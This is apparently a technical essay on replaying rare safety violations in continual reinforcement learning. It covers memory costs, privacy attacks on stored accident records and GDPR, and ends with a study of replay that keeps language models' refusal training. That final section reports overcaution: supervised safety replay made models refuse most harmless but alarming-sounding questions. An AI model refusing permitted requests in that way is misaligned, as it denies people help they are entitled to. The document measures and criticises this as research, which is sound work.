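A constraint on average cost can't protect against a hazard that the agent seldom meets. Suppose the delivery robot passes the open stairwell on one delivery in 1,000, and falls on one pass in 1,000 before forgetting but on half of them afterwards. Each pass is now 500 times as dangerous, but the average number of falls per delivery rises only from 0.000001 to 0.0005, a twentieth of a limit of 0.01. Testers need about 6,000 random deliveries for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, but only five attempts if they start the robot at the top of the stairs.

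Averaging over time hides another kind of failure, in which the robot forgets a danger and quickly relearns it. Suppose the robot returns to the first building as task 11 and keeps training. It falls 50 times in the first few thousand steps, learns to avoid the stairs again and never falls after that. Its total cost is 95% lower than on the first visit, when it fell 1,000 times, but a robot that remembered the stairs would have hardly fallen at all. Operators care about those first steps because they might stop the robot after one fall.

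*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better view of this period by aligning runs by the time since conditions last changed and plotting the probability of a violation at each point. Violations came in sparse bursts, and the curves stayed jagged even after the researchers combined many runs, so measuring a brief danger reliably takes more than a handful of seeds.

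A safety layer can reduce the risk during that window without restoring the policy's memory. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a simulated car predicts changes in traffic while merging onto a highway. If it predicts that conditions will change faster than it has adapted before, its constraints tighten in advance. The car had fewer violations than cars with fixed constraints or no constraints, and its reward stayed competitive. But it read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car can't do.

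Averages over tasks can hide losses in the same way. In the driving study by Li and colleagues, the 12 PlanTF runs lost 116 passes on earlier scene groups and gained 117, compared with the results just after training on each group. The average barely changed, but a scene that is no longer safe matters more to the operator than a new success elsewhere. Counting the scenes that change from pass to fail reveals these losses.

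A direct test for the delivery robot would be to train an off-policy agent with a cost critic on all ten buildings, once with a reserved violation buffer and once with a reservoir of the same total size. Researchers would then freeze both policies to prevent relearning and start them from first-building danger states that neither had trained on. They would count falls from each starting point and also record deliveries, since a robot that has stopped making deliveries would also have no falls.

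## How much memory does it take?

The delivery robot's limit of 10,000 slots matches the size used in published experiments and isn't set by hardware. If the robot reads its state from joint and position sensors, 10,000 transitions take up less than 9 MB, so it could keep all 1,000 falls, each with the 20 steps before it. Memory use becomes serious when the state is a camera image, but even then the falls account for a small part of it.

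### The size of one transition

In the benchmark by Coursey and colleagues, the four-legged Ant has a state of 105 numbers and an action of 8. A transition contains two states, an action, a reward, a cost and an end-of-episode mark. At four bytes a number, that makes

$$(105+8+1+1+105+1)\times 4=884\ \text{bytes}.$$

A million transitions take about 0.9 GB. A fall with its run-up is 21 transitions, so 1,000 falls take 18.6 MB.

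Camera images need far more memory. Grossman and Plancher (2023) calculate in *Differentially Encoded Observation Spaces for Perceptive Reinforcement Learning* that a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels takes about 7 kB. Agents usually receive the last four images together, because a single image doesn't show movement, so a state takes 28 kB and a transition with two states takes 56 kB. A million transitions take 56 GB, and the 1,000 falls take 1.2 GB.

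Most of this memory holds repeated images. Consecutive states share three of their four images, and the next state of one step is the starting state of the following step. Grossman and Plancher therefore store each image once and rebuild the stacks from pointers. The 21 steps of a fall then need 25 images instead of 168, and the 1,000 falls take up 0.18 GB. A reservoir saves less because it keeps scattered transitions, each of which needs five images of its own, compared with about one per step in a long recording.

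The table compares the falls with two other kinds of data, on the assumption that the robot keeps 30,000 ordinary transitions from each of ten buildings, or 3% of its experience, and five safe passes of 20 steps for every fall. The ordinary transitions are in long unbroken recordings.

| Data | Transitions | 105-number state | Stacked images | Each image once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experience, ten buildings | 300,000 | 265 MB | 16.9 GB | 2.1 GB |
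| Five safe passes per fall | 100,000 | 88 MB | 5.6 GB | 0.85 GB |
| 1,000 falls with run-ups | 21,000 | 19 MB | 1.2 GB | 0.18 GB |

The falls account for about 5% of the total.

### A benchmark that ran out of memory

These figures make it hard to explain why a replay agent tested by Coursey and colleagues, which had a buffer of 5,000,000 transitions, ran out of memory on the Ant and the robot arm. The researchers blame the larger state spaces and consider the failure a limitation of replay in realistic environments.

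At four bytes per number, 5,000,000 transitions take 0.9 GB for HalfCheetah, 2.3 GB for the arm and 4.4 GB for the Ant. The computer had 256 GB of memory. To fill it with the arm's data, the program would have needed more than 100 times the data's raw size. Several runs sharing the machine, eight-byte numbers and extra copies of the data could explain part of the gap, but the paper gives no memory measurements, so the cause is unknown.

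Programs use more memory than the raw data. *DyJR* (2026), a paper on a replay method for language models, reports that 0.050 GiB of text data raised GPU memory use by 0.41 GiB across four GPUs. Much of that increase is probably a fixed overhead on each GPU, which would matter less for a larger buffer. The Ant and arm failures are therefore better evidence about one implementation than about replay in general. A buffer with 1,000 falls and the steps leading up to them would hold about 1/240 as many transitions as the buffers in those experiments.

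### What costs more than the violations

Safe passes can take far more space than accidents. For the buffer to match the true clip rate of 1% at the narrow doorway, it must hold 99 safe passes for each clip. With 1,000 clips and 20 steps per pass, that is about 2,000,000 transitions, or 1.8 GB with the 105-number state. With a running count of clips and passes, you can store the same rate in a few bytes.

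Retaining ordinary skills from earlier tasks also takes memory. In *ACCRUE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught robots a sequence of assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg and meshing gears, and kept the last N episodes from each finished task. On one sequence of three simulated tasks, average final success rose from 0.847 with 10 episodes per task to 0.925 with 100, then fell to 0.903 with 200. They say the 100 to 200 episodes make up about 3% of the total replay buffer, and conclude that replaying more old data doesn't always help.

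The rise up to 100 episodes is steady and believable. The drop at 200 may be chance, because what appears to be the same 100-episode setup scored 0.961 in another of their experiments, and the two 100-episode scores differ by more than the scores for 100 and 200 do. On a real robot arm, 20 episodes per task were enough for every earlier task to succeed in at least 18 of 20 trials. These results all measure task success, not accidents.

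The amount of data needed also depends on which network trains on it. Kim and colleagues used the old episodes only to keep the policy's outputs close to the previous policy's. When they also trained the critic on these episodes, final success fell from 0.961 to 0.925. They argue that a few episodes cover too little of a task for reliable value estimates. Violation replay could have the same problem because it relies on a cost critic.

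*Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) identifies one way a small buffer makes a critic's estimates wrong. The training target for a transition includes the critic's estimate for the next state. If no transition in the buffer starts there, nothing corrects that estimate, and it drifts as the network changes. In a simulated pinball game, a critic trained on isolated transitions diverged, while one trained on the same number of linked transitions learned the correct values.

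When a fall is stored with the steps leading up to it, each record's next state is the start of the following record, and the fall ends the episode, so it needs no following record. Ordinary transitions scattered through a reservoir lack these links. The designer should therefore store ordinary experience in connected sequences too, even though the same number of slots then covers fewer separate occasions.

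Panahi and colleagues' own method shrinks ordinary experience by storing one long step in place of ten short ones, with the end of each long step serving as the start of the next. In 12 Atari games, with each agent learning a single game, it did better overall than a buffer of a million transitions while storing a tenth as much, and slightly worse while storing a fiftieth. The method suits run-ups to violations less well because it drops the steps in between, where the robot might still have turned away. It also weights good outcomes more heavily than bad ones to make up for the mistakes of older policies. Applied to safety costs, the same correction would make a dangerous action look safer than it is.

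Replay can also make training slower. If the robot adds 26 violations to each batch of 256, every update processes about 10% more data. If the violations replace ordinary transitions instead, updates take no longer, but the robot learns less from its current building. Wołczyk and colleagues tried keeping all 20 million transitions from a sequence of 20 robot-arm tasks. Enlarging the batch to 512 made training significantly longer, and the method still didn't work very well, so keeping every transition doesn't guarantee against forgetting.

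Replaying text can take very little memory and running time. In the language-model experiments in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), the largest replay buffer took an estimated 444 kB, and replay added 2.4% to the learner's running time in the one setup where the researchers timed it.

### More tasks, more hazards

Suppose the robot works in K buildings and keeps n ordinary transitions from each. It also keeps m accidents for each of H hazard types, with a run-up of k steps and j safe passes per accident. At b bytes per transition, the memory it needs is

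$$b\,\big(Kn+Hm\,[(k+1)+jk]\big).$$

Memory use grows linearly. With the numbers in the table and 100 accidents per hazard type, each new building adds about 27 MB and each new hazard type about 11 MB. A hundred buildings with one new hazard each would need 3.7 GB, or about 31 GB with images if the buffer stores each image only once.

Space in the batch runs short much sooner than memory does. If violations make up 10% of each batch and there are ten hazard types, each type gets 1%. In the rough drift model, the error at a hazard is inversely proportional to its share of the training data, so the error at the stairwell would be ten times as large as with the full 10%. To give each type 10%, the designer would have to double the batch or give up all the new experience in it.

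*Same State, Different Task* (2021) describes the same problem with whole tasks. An agent with a separate buffer for every task performed close to the best possible, but according to the paper, the method doesn't scale to many tasks. The agent used a quarter of its updates on a randomly chosen earlier task. By the end of a sequence of ten tasks, each old task would get one update in 36.

A replay buffer of fixed size has to drop some data to make room for each new task. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) describes a common method for robots. The buffer keeps 20% of the first task's episodes, then 10% of the episodes from each of the first two tasks, and so on. It discards older episodes at random. After ten tasks, 2% of each task's episodes remain. If the robot hit a glass door in ten episodes of one task, there is an 82%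 chance that none of them remain.

The designer can do better by choosing what to drop. Near-duplicate accidents are the least harmful to drop, followed by ordinary experience from buildings that resemble one another. The last accident of any type should stay. That isn't possible when there are more types than the buffer can hold, as with 60 hazards and room for only 47 segments. It then makes more sense to enlarge the violation buffer and store less ordinary data, since 13 more segments take only 273 of the 10,000 slots.

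### Merging similar states

*Map-based experience replay* (Hafez, Immisch and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of transitions with a map. Each node is a state, and each arrow between nodes records the number of moves between them and their average action and reward. If the nearest node is too far from a new state, the state becomes a new node. Otherwise, the method moves the nearest node slightly towards the new state and averages the new action and reward into the arrow. To produce a training example, it picks a node at random and follows one of its arrows, favouring those that the agent has used most.

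The paper's headline result is 40% to 80% fewer stored samples with small losses in performance, on four simulated control tasks that agents learned separately. Its discussion puts the saving without much loss at only 20% to 40%. For HalfCheetah, the text gives savings of 80% and 60% for two settings, but a setting that merged more states still used about 40% of the memory. The 80% and 60% are therefore probably the shares of memory still in use. Agents kept their performance with about 20% of the memory on only one task, reaching for a target.

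The savings are also measured in nodes rather than bytes, and they leave out the arrows. The method represents its arrows as tables with a row and a column for every node. Stored in full, a single table for 60,000 nodes would have 3.6 billion entries, so the method would need a compact format to save memory. Training took between 2 and more than 22 times as long.

The sampling rule suits safety because it picks nodes evenly, so the top of the stairs comes up as often as a busy corridor. It also follows arrows by their counts, so falls and safe passes keep their true proportions. But this works only if a fall leads to a different node from a safe pass. If the robot clips a door frame and ends up almost where it would have been anyway, the map merges the two outcomes. The method gives the newest value a weight of 0.7. Accidents should stay out of the merging because, if the method averaged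 costs in the same way, the recorded cost of a clip would drop from 1 to less than 0.03 after three clean passes.

### Smaller images

Grossman and Plancher also compress the images without losing any detail. They store the first image in each group of four in full, and only the pixels that changed for the other three. In total, their method reduced memory use by up to 14.2 times on Atari games and 16.7 times on simulated robots. It did not affect final scores, but it made training about 30% slower for off-policy agents.

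The method would save less memory with a camera on a moving robot, because most of the picture changes at every step. When more than a quarter of the pixels change, the list of changes takes more memory than the image, so the method stores the full image instead. The researchers had also removed the checkerboard pattern from the simulated robots' floor, leaving it plain.

Lossy compression can save more but may erase the hazard. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) describes an agent that replaces each pixel's three 32-bit numbers with one 8-bit code. That is a 12-fold reduction, although the paper reports 24-fold. For ordinary colour images, which use 8 bits per colour, the reduction would be threefold. The researchers built the codes beforehand from observations on other tasks. If the delivery robot's codes came from buildings without stairs, the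 edge of the top step might get the same code as the floor around it.

### Storing features, and why they go stale

A network that learns from images usually has two parts. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, its features, and the rest of the network works from those. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*, freeze the encoder early in training and from then on store features in place of images. If P is the size of the image stack in bytes, L the number of features, N the number of encoders and K the number of randomly altered copies of each image, the same memory holds

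$$\frac{P}{4NKL}$$

times as many transitions. With four stacked images, one encoder, four copies and 50 features, the buffer holds 35 times as many. The copies are there because many agents learn from randomly shifted or cropped images, which is no longer possible after the image is gone.

The frozen agents performed about as well as ordinary ones. The encoders changed most in the first 20% of training and little afterwards, but the researchers had to use trial and error to choose when to freeze them. These agents learned one task at a time. A robot that moves to a new building may need its encoder to learn new things, such as what a glass door looks like.

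If the encoder keeps training, the stored features go stale. Suppose the robot stores features of the stairwell in building 1, and by building 5 the encoder produces different features for the same view. Replay then trains the cost critic to predict danger from the old features, but when the robot returns to the stairs, the critic receives the new ones and may not predict danger from them.

Kim and colleagues avoid this by using a separate, frozen image encoder. When they switched to features from the robot model, which changes with every task, final success fell from 0.961 to 0.883. The two encoders also differ in other ways, so staleness may not explain the whole drop. Freezing also has a drawback, since *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that forcing a network to keep its old representations limits what it can learn later.

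The other remedy is to recompute the features whenever the encoder changes. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that does this for its stored archives after every task. This is practical because each step of its records takes only 11 numbers. With camera input, recomputing requires keeping the original images, which cancels the memory saved by storing features.

The original images of the 1,000 falls take 0.18 GB, so the designer can keep them and recompute the features of all 25,000 images after each building. Storing features makes more sense for the ordinary experience, which takes up most of the space and which the robot can collect again if the features become outdated.

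## What are the privacy costs of keeping violations?

Most images of the delivery robot's 1,000 falls show only an empty stairwell, but records of other accidents are more sensitive. Suppose the robot has also run into 20 people in the lobby of the first building. Each record holds about two seconds of video in which the robot hits someone, and perhaps hurts them, where they live. Blurring the faces may not hide who they are, because accidents are so rare that the date, the building and the delivery schedule can be enough to identify them.

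The methods that protect the robot's memory also increase this exposure. An ordinary reservoir would almost certainly discard a given image of a passer-by eventually, but a violation buffer can keep every collision record permanently. At a replay share of 10%, training uses each of 1,000 stored records about 230,000 times over the nine later buildings.

### Leaks from the buffer and leaks from the policy

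Anyone who copies the buffer has the records themselves. The buffer is small enough to copy quickly, and it contains only accidents. Encryption, access controls and keeping the buffer off the robot all reduce this risk. Sharing the buffer among a fleet increases it, because every robot then stores the other robots' accidents too.

The trained policy can leak private information even if nobody copies the buffer. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For many datasets the answer reveals little, but a violation buffer contains only accidents and the moments leading up to them, so confirming that it includes a record of a certain person confirms that the robot had an accident with them.

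Training can also leak private data when robots learn together by exchanging gradients, the weight changes computed from their data, instead of the data itself. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds observations and actions from a sequence of gradients. It recovered the actions almost perfectly, and the typical error in the reconstructed images was about 11% of the brightness range. The attack works on gradients from on-policy algorithms, and the paper leaves off-policy ones to future work.

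### An attack on off-policy agents

Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked policies trained by an off-policy algorithm called BCQ, which learns from a fixed batch of another agent's experience. The attacker can't see inside the policy, but can watch what it does from a given starting state. The attack has four steps:

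1. Collect new trajectories with the same kind of exploring agent, and train "shadow" policies on some of them. The attacker knows exactly which trajectories each shadow policy used.
2. Pair each trajectory with one that the shadow policy produces from the same starting state. Keep only the actions.
3. Train a classifier to tell pairs whose first trajectory was in the policy's training data from pairs whose first trajectory was not.
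4. Apply the classifier to pairs made with the target policy.

The researchers ran the attack on three simulated robots, with the classifier judging either one trajectory or 50 at a time. The table gives its accuracy as single/group, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Longest episode, in steps | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.94 |
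| 100 | 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.71 / 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.98 |

The abstract reports accuracy above 84% for single trajectories, but accuracy reached 84% only on Hopper, with episodes of up to 500 steps and an error of ±11 points.

The attack worked better with longer episodes, which gave the classifier more actions and also improved the policy. Gomrokchi and colleagues attribute the extra leakage to the better policy, whose behaviour has a more predictable relation to its training data. If they are right, a 21-step accident segment isn't safe just because it is short. Accuracy also dropped when the researchers trained the classifier on shuffled steps, even though the replay buffer had already shuffled them for the policy.

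Even with 83% accuracy, the classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In the Hopper test with 200 steps, it caught 87% of the training trajectories and wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the others. If only one candidate trajectory in 100 had been in the training data, fewer than one in 20 of the trajectories it flagged would have been.

It is also unclear how well the attack would work on violations. BCQ favours actions similar to those in its data, so its policy resembles its training trajectories, whereas violation replay trains the policy away from the recorded action. The cost critic probably reveals more than the policy because it learns to predict the outcome of each stored accident, so an operator should not let outsiders query it.

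### Unusual records leak most

The risk is also uneven, which average accuracy doesn't show. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, trained 200,000 image classifiers on random halves of a 50,000-image dataset and measured how often an attack could tell whether each image had been used in training. The most exposed images were generally outliers, such as atypical or mislabelled pictures. With its threshold set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images that had not been used, the attack correctly flagged 1.5% of those that had.

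The researchers then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and retrained the model. If nothing else had changed, the attack would have identified 0.1% of the remaining members. It identified 0.6%, because images that had been safe became the new outliers. An operator who deletes the most identifiable collision from the buffer may therefore make the next most unusual one easier to detect.

Removing near-copies of a record can expose the one that remains. For the five images whose exposure rose most after the researchers removed duplicates, deleting one or two copies raised the attack's advantage over guessing by an average of 42 percentage points. The violation buffer's rule of merging similar accidents may have the same effect, protecting the people in the discarded segments but leaving the person in the surviving segment more exposed. Extra copies of the same record don't help because, as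 Carlini and colleagues point out, two copies change the model more than one does. Heavy replay of a single record probably exposes it for the same reason, though they did not test this.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a network memorises an image by how far its confidence in the correct label drops when that image is left out of training. When a classifier learned ten groups of image classes in turn with a buffer of 500 images, its accuracy on highly memorised images dropped sharply within two further tasks. It stayed high when all past data was available. Forgetting therefore gives unusual records some natural privacy, which replay removes. Keeping highly memorised images in the buffer improved overall accuracy only when the buffer was large. When the buffer was small, keeping typical images worked better.

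### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The number ε caps the factor by which one record can change the probability of a result. The factor is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and almost 3,000 when ε is 8. The number δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the cap. When both numbers are small, someone who studies the trained policy learns almost nothing about whether a given record was in the data.

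The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to clip each record's gradient to a maximum length and add random noise to every update. Each update uses up some of the privacy budget, and a record uses more if it is more likely to be in the batch. Violation replay uses a lot of the budget because each stored accident has a 2.6% chance of being in any batch, about 100 times its chance in a uniform draw from all million transitions of task 1, and replay continues for 9,000,000 updates. But anything computed from a private result without going back to the records uses no more of the budget.

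### A hazard seen 20 times

A policy can't both learn from an event and be almost unaffected by it. Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*, use a rule that extends the guarantee to datasets that differ in k records:

$$\varepsilon_k=k\varepsilon,\qquad \delta_k=\delta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}e^{j\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose that without the 20 lobby collisions, training would have a 1% chance of producing a policy that is careful around people there. Under differential privacy with an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, the 20 records can raise that chance to at most about 7.5% with any algorithm. With an ε of 1, the bound no longer limits the effect of 20 records, but a hazard recorded only once can raise the chance to at most about 2.7%. These limits don't apply to caution that comes from a written rule or a simulator, because it doesn't depend on anybody's records.

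Even where the bound allows learning, the noise added for privacy may prevent it. Störk tested this on a compact summary of a task's data, a matrix that records how the features vary together and can be used to generate training samples. When the summary was computed from 600 samples, with an ε of 8 and a δ of 0.00001, the noisy version kept 99% fidelity, and a membership attack did no better than chance. With few samples, the summary could not be both private and useful, because one sample can change an average over n samples by up to 2/n and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change.

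For 20 collisions, the noise must be 30 times as large as for 600 samples. If the summary covers 100 features, scaled so that no real pattern in the matrix can be stronger than 1, the standard formula gives noise that distorts the matrix by about 0.04 with 600 samples and about 1.2 with 20. With 20 collisions, the noise would therefore be stronger than any pattern they shared. An ε of 8 is also a weak privacy guarantee, and matching the 600-sample accuracy with an ε of 1 would take about 3,700 samples. Störk's test was small and involved no agent, but the 2/n limit applies to any average of this kind. A fleet could reach a few thousand collisions by pooling its records, but it would first need a safe way to do so.

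### Private generators

Generative replay seems to avoid the privacy costs of keeping records, since the operator can train a generator once with differential privacy, delete the records, and replay samples from the generator for as long as needed. Farquhar and Gal (2019) proposed this in *Differentially Private Continual Learning* for institutions such as hospitals that may not be able to keep patient data permanently. They trained a separate generative adversarial network with noisy gradients for each class in each task, then discarded the data.

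They tested the method on five tasks, each of which involved telling two handwritten digits apart. When they treated 1% of the data as public and used it without protection, the private generators (with an ε of 1 or 2 each) did better than replaying that 1% alone. Without public data, results were far worse than with ordinary generators, even at an ε of 5 and a δ of 0.0001, which they call excessively generous. One per cent of the robot's 20 collisions is less than one collision, so its public data would have to come from staged accidents or a simulator.

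*PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to reinforcement learning. It trains a diffusion model on public data, then fine-tunes it privately on sensitive transitions or whole trajectories. In simulated mazes, agents trained on the synthetic transitions earned average normalised returns of 51.9 at ε = 1 and 69.3 at ε = 10, against at most 18.9 for four older methods. Public pre-training helped here too, since returns in one maze fell by about a quarter without it. The tests measured reward on tasks learned separately and did not measure accidents or forgetting.

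PrivORL has one version that protects single transitions and another that protects whole trajectories. A person in a lobby collision appears in all 21 steps of the segment. If the operator protects only single transitions, with an ε of 1, the guarantee for the person weakens to an ε of 21, which allows their data to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than a billion. A violation buffer therefore needs protection for whole segments, or for all of a person's segments together if someone can appear in several.

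Private training can also increase forgetting. *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA* (2026) studied private continual training of LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to a frozen model. Privately trained models retained less of what they had learned earlier than models trained without privacy, even when both did equally well on the new task. The paper's method recovers part of this loss by reusing information that earlier training had already made private.

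The timing of updates can also compromise people's privacy. If the operator sends out a new policy the day after every accident, the release reveals that an accident happened. Chan and colleagues hide even whether someone took part by holding events back and releasing them in groups of random size, between U and 2U, where U grows in proportion to (1/ε) log(1/δ). With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, that expression is about 12, though a constant factor could make the groups larger. If only accidents trigger updates, and the fleet has 20 a year, a lesson could take months to reach the robots.

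### What European law requires

The storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose for the data requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the organisation no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. A violation buffer is meant to last as long as the robot is in use, so the operator has to explain why preventing collisions requires keeping footage of identifiable people. Footage that reveals an injury may also count as health data, which Article 9 protects more strictly.

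Other laws require organisations to keep records. The EU's 1989 directive on safety at work requires employers to keep a list of accidents that leave a worker unfit for work for more than three working days. The AI Act requires providers and operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where a legal obligation requires the organisation to process the data, or where the organisation needs the data for a legal claim.

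These exceptions cover the accident file, but not necessarily the replay buffer. Article 5 also limits the use of personal data to purposes compatible with the one the organisation collected it for, and a legal duty to record an accident doesn't require the organisation to train on the recording. It is safer to keep the footage in a restricted file for as long as the law requires, and to train on a separate copy in which no people appear.

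EU Regulation 2019/2144 already does something similar for cars. It requires event data recorders that store a car's speed, braking and position from shortly before a collision until just after it. The data must be anonymised, and the recorder must not be able to store anything that identifies the car or its owner. The robot could likewise record the person in the lobby as a moving obstacle with a position, a speed and a width. If its cost critic needs images, the operator could render the scene again with an artificial figure. The operator should also remove exact times and places, because they can identify someone too.

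### What happens to the policy after a deletion

Deleting a record from the buffer doesn't change the policy's weights. When Kozal and colleagues tested a method that kept no old data, it didn't lose all its accuracy on memorised images at once, which suggests that traces of them remained in the network. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge how likely it is that someone could extract the data from the model or obtain it through queries. They may order an operator to erase unlawfully used training data or, in some cases, the model.

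The most thorough remedy is to retrain without the record, but a continual agent usually can't. By task 10, the delivery robot has discarded almost all the experience from its first nine buildings, so there is too little left to retrain on. The alternative is machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to remove the record's influence.

Störk's experiments suggest that this works when the data to be removed shares few features with the rest. When the features were almost entirely different, a single adjustment gave an accuracy of 0.991 on the remaining tasks, against 0.993 for retraining. When the tasks shared most of their features, the same adjustment lowered that accuracy by 0.37. The experiments used digit classifiers in which only the last layer learned, and they deleted whole tasks. A lobby collision is probably closer to the harder case, since the features that help predict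 a collision with one pedestrian also help predict a collision with the next.

Deleting one collision record should have little effect on the robot's caution if 19 similar ones remain in the buffer. But if the record was the only one of its kind, such as a collision with a wheelchair, the robot will begin to forget what it learned from it once replay stops. Carlini and colleagues also warn that removing some people's records can expose others whose records remain, and that an attacker could choose which records to have deleted to expose a particular person.

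Before erasing the only record of a hazard, the operator should stage the same situation with a dummy or in a simulator, add the new segments to the buffer, and check that the cost critic still predicts the danger. The new segments have to be based on a general description of the accident, because a frame-by-frame copy of the original would still be a record of the person.

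## Does replay preserve safety training in language models?

Replay can keep a language model refusing harmful requests while it learns other tasks, but some forms of replay also make it refuse many harmless ones. Researchers have tested replay in language models more directly than violation replay in robots, including over several tasks in sequence. Nearly all of these tests examine written answers rather than the actions of agents.

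### The parallel and its limits

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it to decline harmful requests. Customers then often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. Even when those examples are harmless, the model may answer harmful requests that it used to decline. The delivery robot loses its caution in much the same way, because the later buildings contain no stairwell, just as the new data contain no harmful requests. Mixing safety examples into the new data is a form of replay.

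In this comparison, a harmful request corresponds to a danger state, a harmful answer to a violation, and a refusal to turning away from the stairs. Refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, corresponds to over-caution.

Replaying safety examples to a language model differs from replaying a robot's falls. A safety example pairs a request with an acceptable answer, so it is more like a corrected action than a record of an accident. The model can learn the answer directly, without a cost critic or the steps leading up to an accident. Developers can also collect as many harmful requests as they like, whereas the number of falls available for replay depends on how often the robot has fallen. Most of the training is supervised, so the model learns to reproduce given answers instead of learning from the results of its own choices.

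### Copying safe answers or matching old outputs

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on generating code, then summarising German texts, then answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and during every task the model also trained on the same 500 replay examples, which made up about 9% of the training data. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal. The other 150 paired a helpful answer with a harmless request worded like an attempt to trick the model. The researchers kept only requests that the original model already handled correctly.

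They compared two ways of using the buffer. Supervised replay trains the model to write the stored answer. Output matching, a kind of distillation, trains it to give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the same score that the original model gave it. The full loss is

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(X),Y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(X_r),Y_r\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(X_r),Z_r\big).$$

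Here f is the model in training, X and Y are the requests and answers of the current task, X<sub>r</sub> and Y<sub>r</sub> are those in the buffer, and Z<sub>r</sub> holds the original model's scores. The cross-entropy, CE, is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. MSE is the mean squared difference between the scores of f and those of the original model. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training, which separates the effect of the stored answers from that of the stored scores.

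The researchers then gave each final model 240 harmful requests from a benchmark, HarmBench, and 500 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from another, OR-Bench-hard. Other language models judged the answers. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless questions refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless questions refused |
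|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

On Mistral, supervised replay cut harmful compliance by 51.1 points from the original model's level but raised refusals of harmless questions by 53.4 points. Output matching cut harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised refusals of harmless questions by 5.1 points.

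Only output matching strictly preserves safety training, and what it preserves depends on the original model. Mistral answered half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and a model trained to match its outputs still does. Llama was much stricter from the start, so matching kept its rate of answering harmful requests low but also preserved its refusals of nearly three quarters of the harmless questions. Supervised replay on Mistral was more like new safety training than preservation of the original training.

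Fine-tuning without replay made both models more likely to answer harmless and harmful questions alike. Llama's refusals of harmless questions fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, while its harmful answers rose. This is probably because every task example shows the model doing what it was asked, which trains it to comply in general. The robot's training in later buildings doesn't have a similar effect, since driving along a corridor doesn't teach it to roll over edges.

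Oversampling violations inflates the robot's cost estimates, and the 350 refusals in the buffer probably affect a language model similarly. The choice of harmless examples may make this worse. They were all elaborate, while the harmful requests were all plainly worded, so the model saw no examples of plain questions that contain an alarming word but are innocent. On Mistral, the researchers tried a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, for two task orders and with both training signals. The model's refusal rate on harmless questions fell by 11 to 15 points, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 1 to 6 points.

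The acceptable amount of over-refusal depends on what people ask. Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, 10 are harmful and 100 are harmless but sound dangerous. At the rates in the table, supervised replay would prevent about five harmful answers from Mistral and cause about 53 extra refusals. Scores on the three tasks would not reveal the problem, since Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every version of the training.

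Task order also had a large effect. Without replay, science questions raised Llama's harmful compliance to only 10.4% when they came first, but models that learned them last ended at 47.7% on average. Tests with a single later task can therefore understate the damage. Harmful compliance rose above the original level in all six possible orders on both models, but training with both signals brought it below that level in all six.

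The contrast between the two signals held across three random seeds and on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, though Gemma's harmful compliance was low to begin with. The researchers did not vary the size of the buffer, and all its examples came from one dataset. They also tested only fixed requests, not attackers who keep rewording a request until it works.

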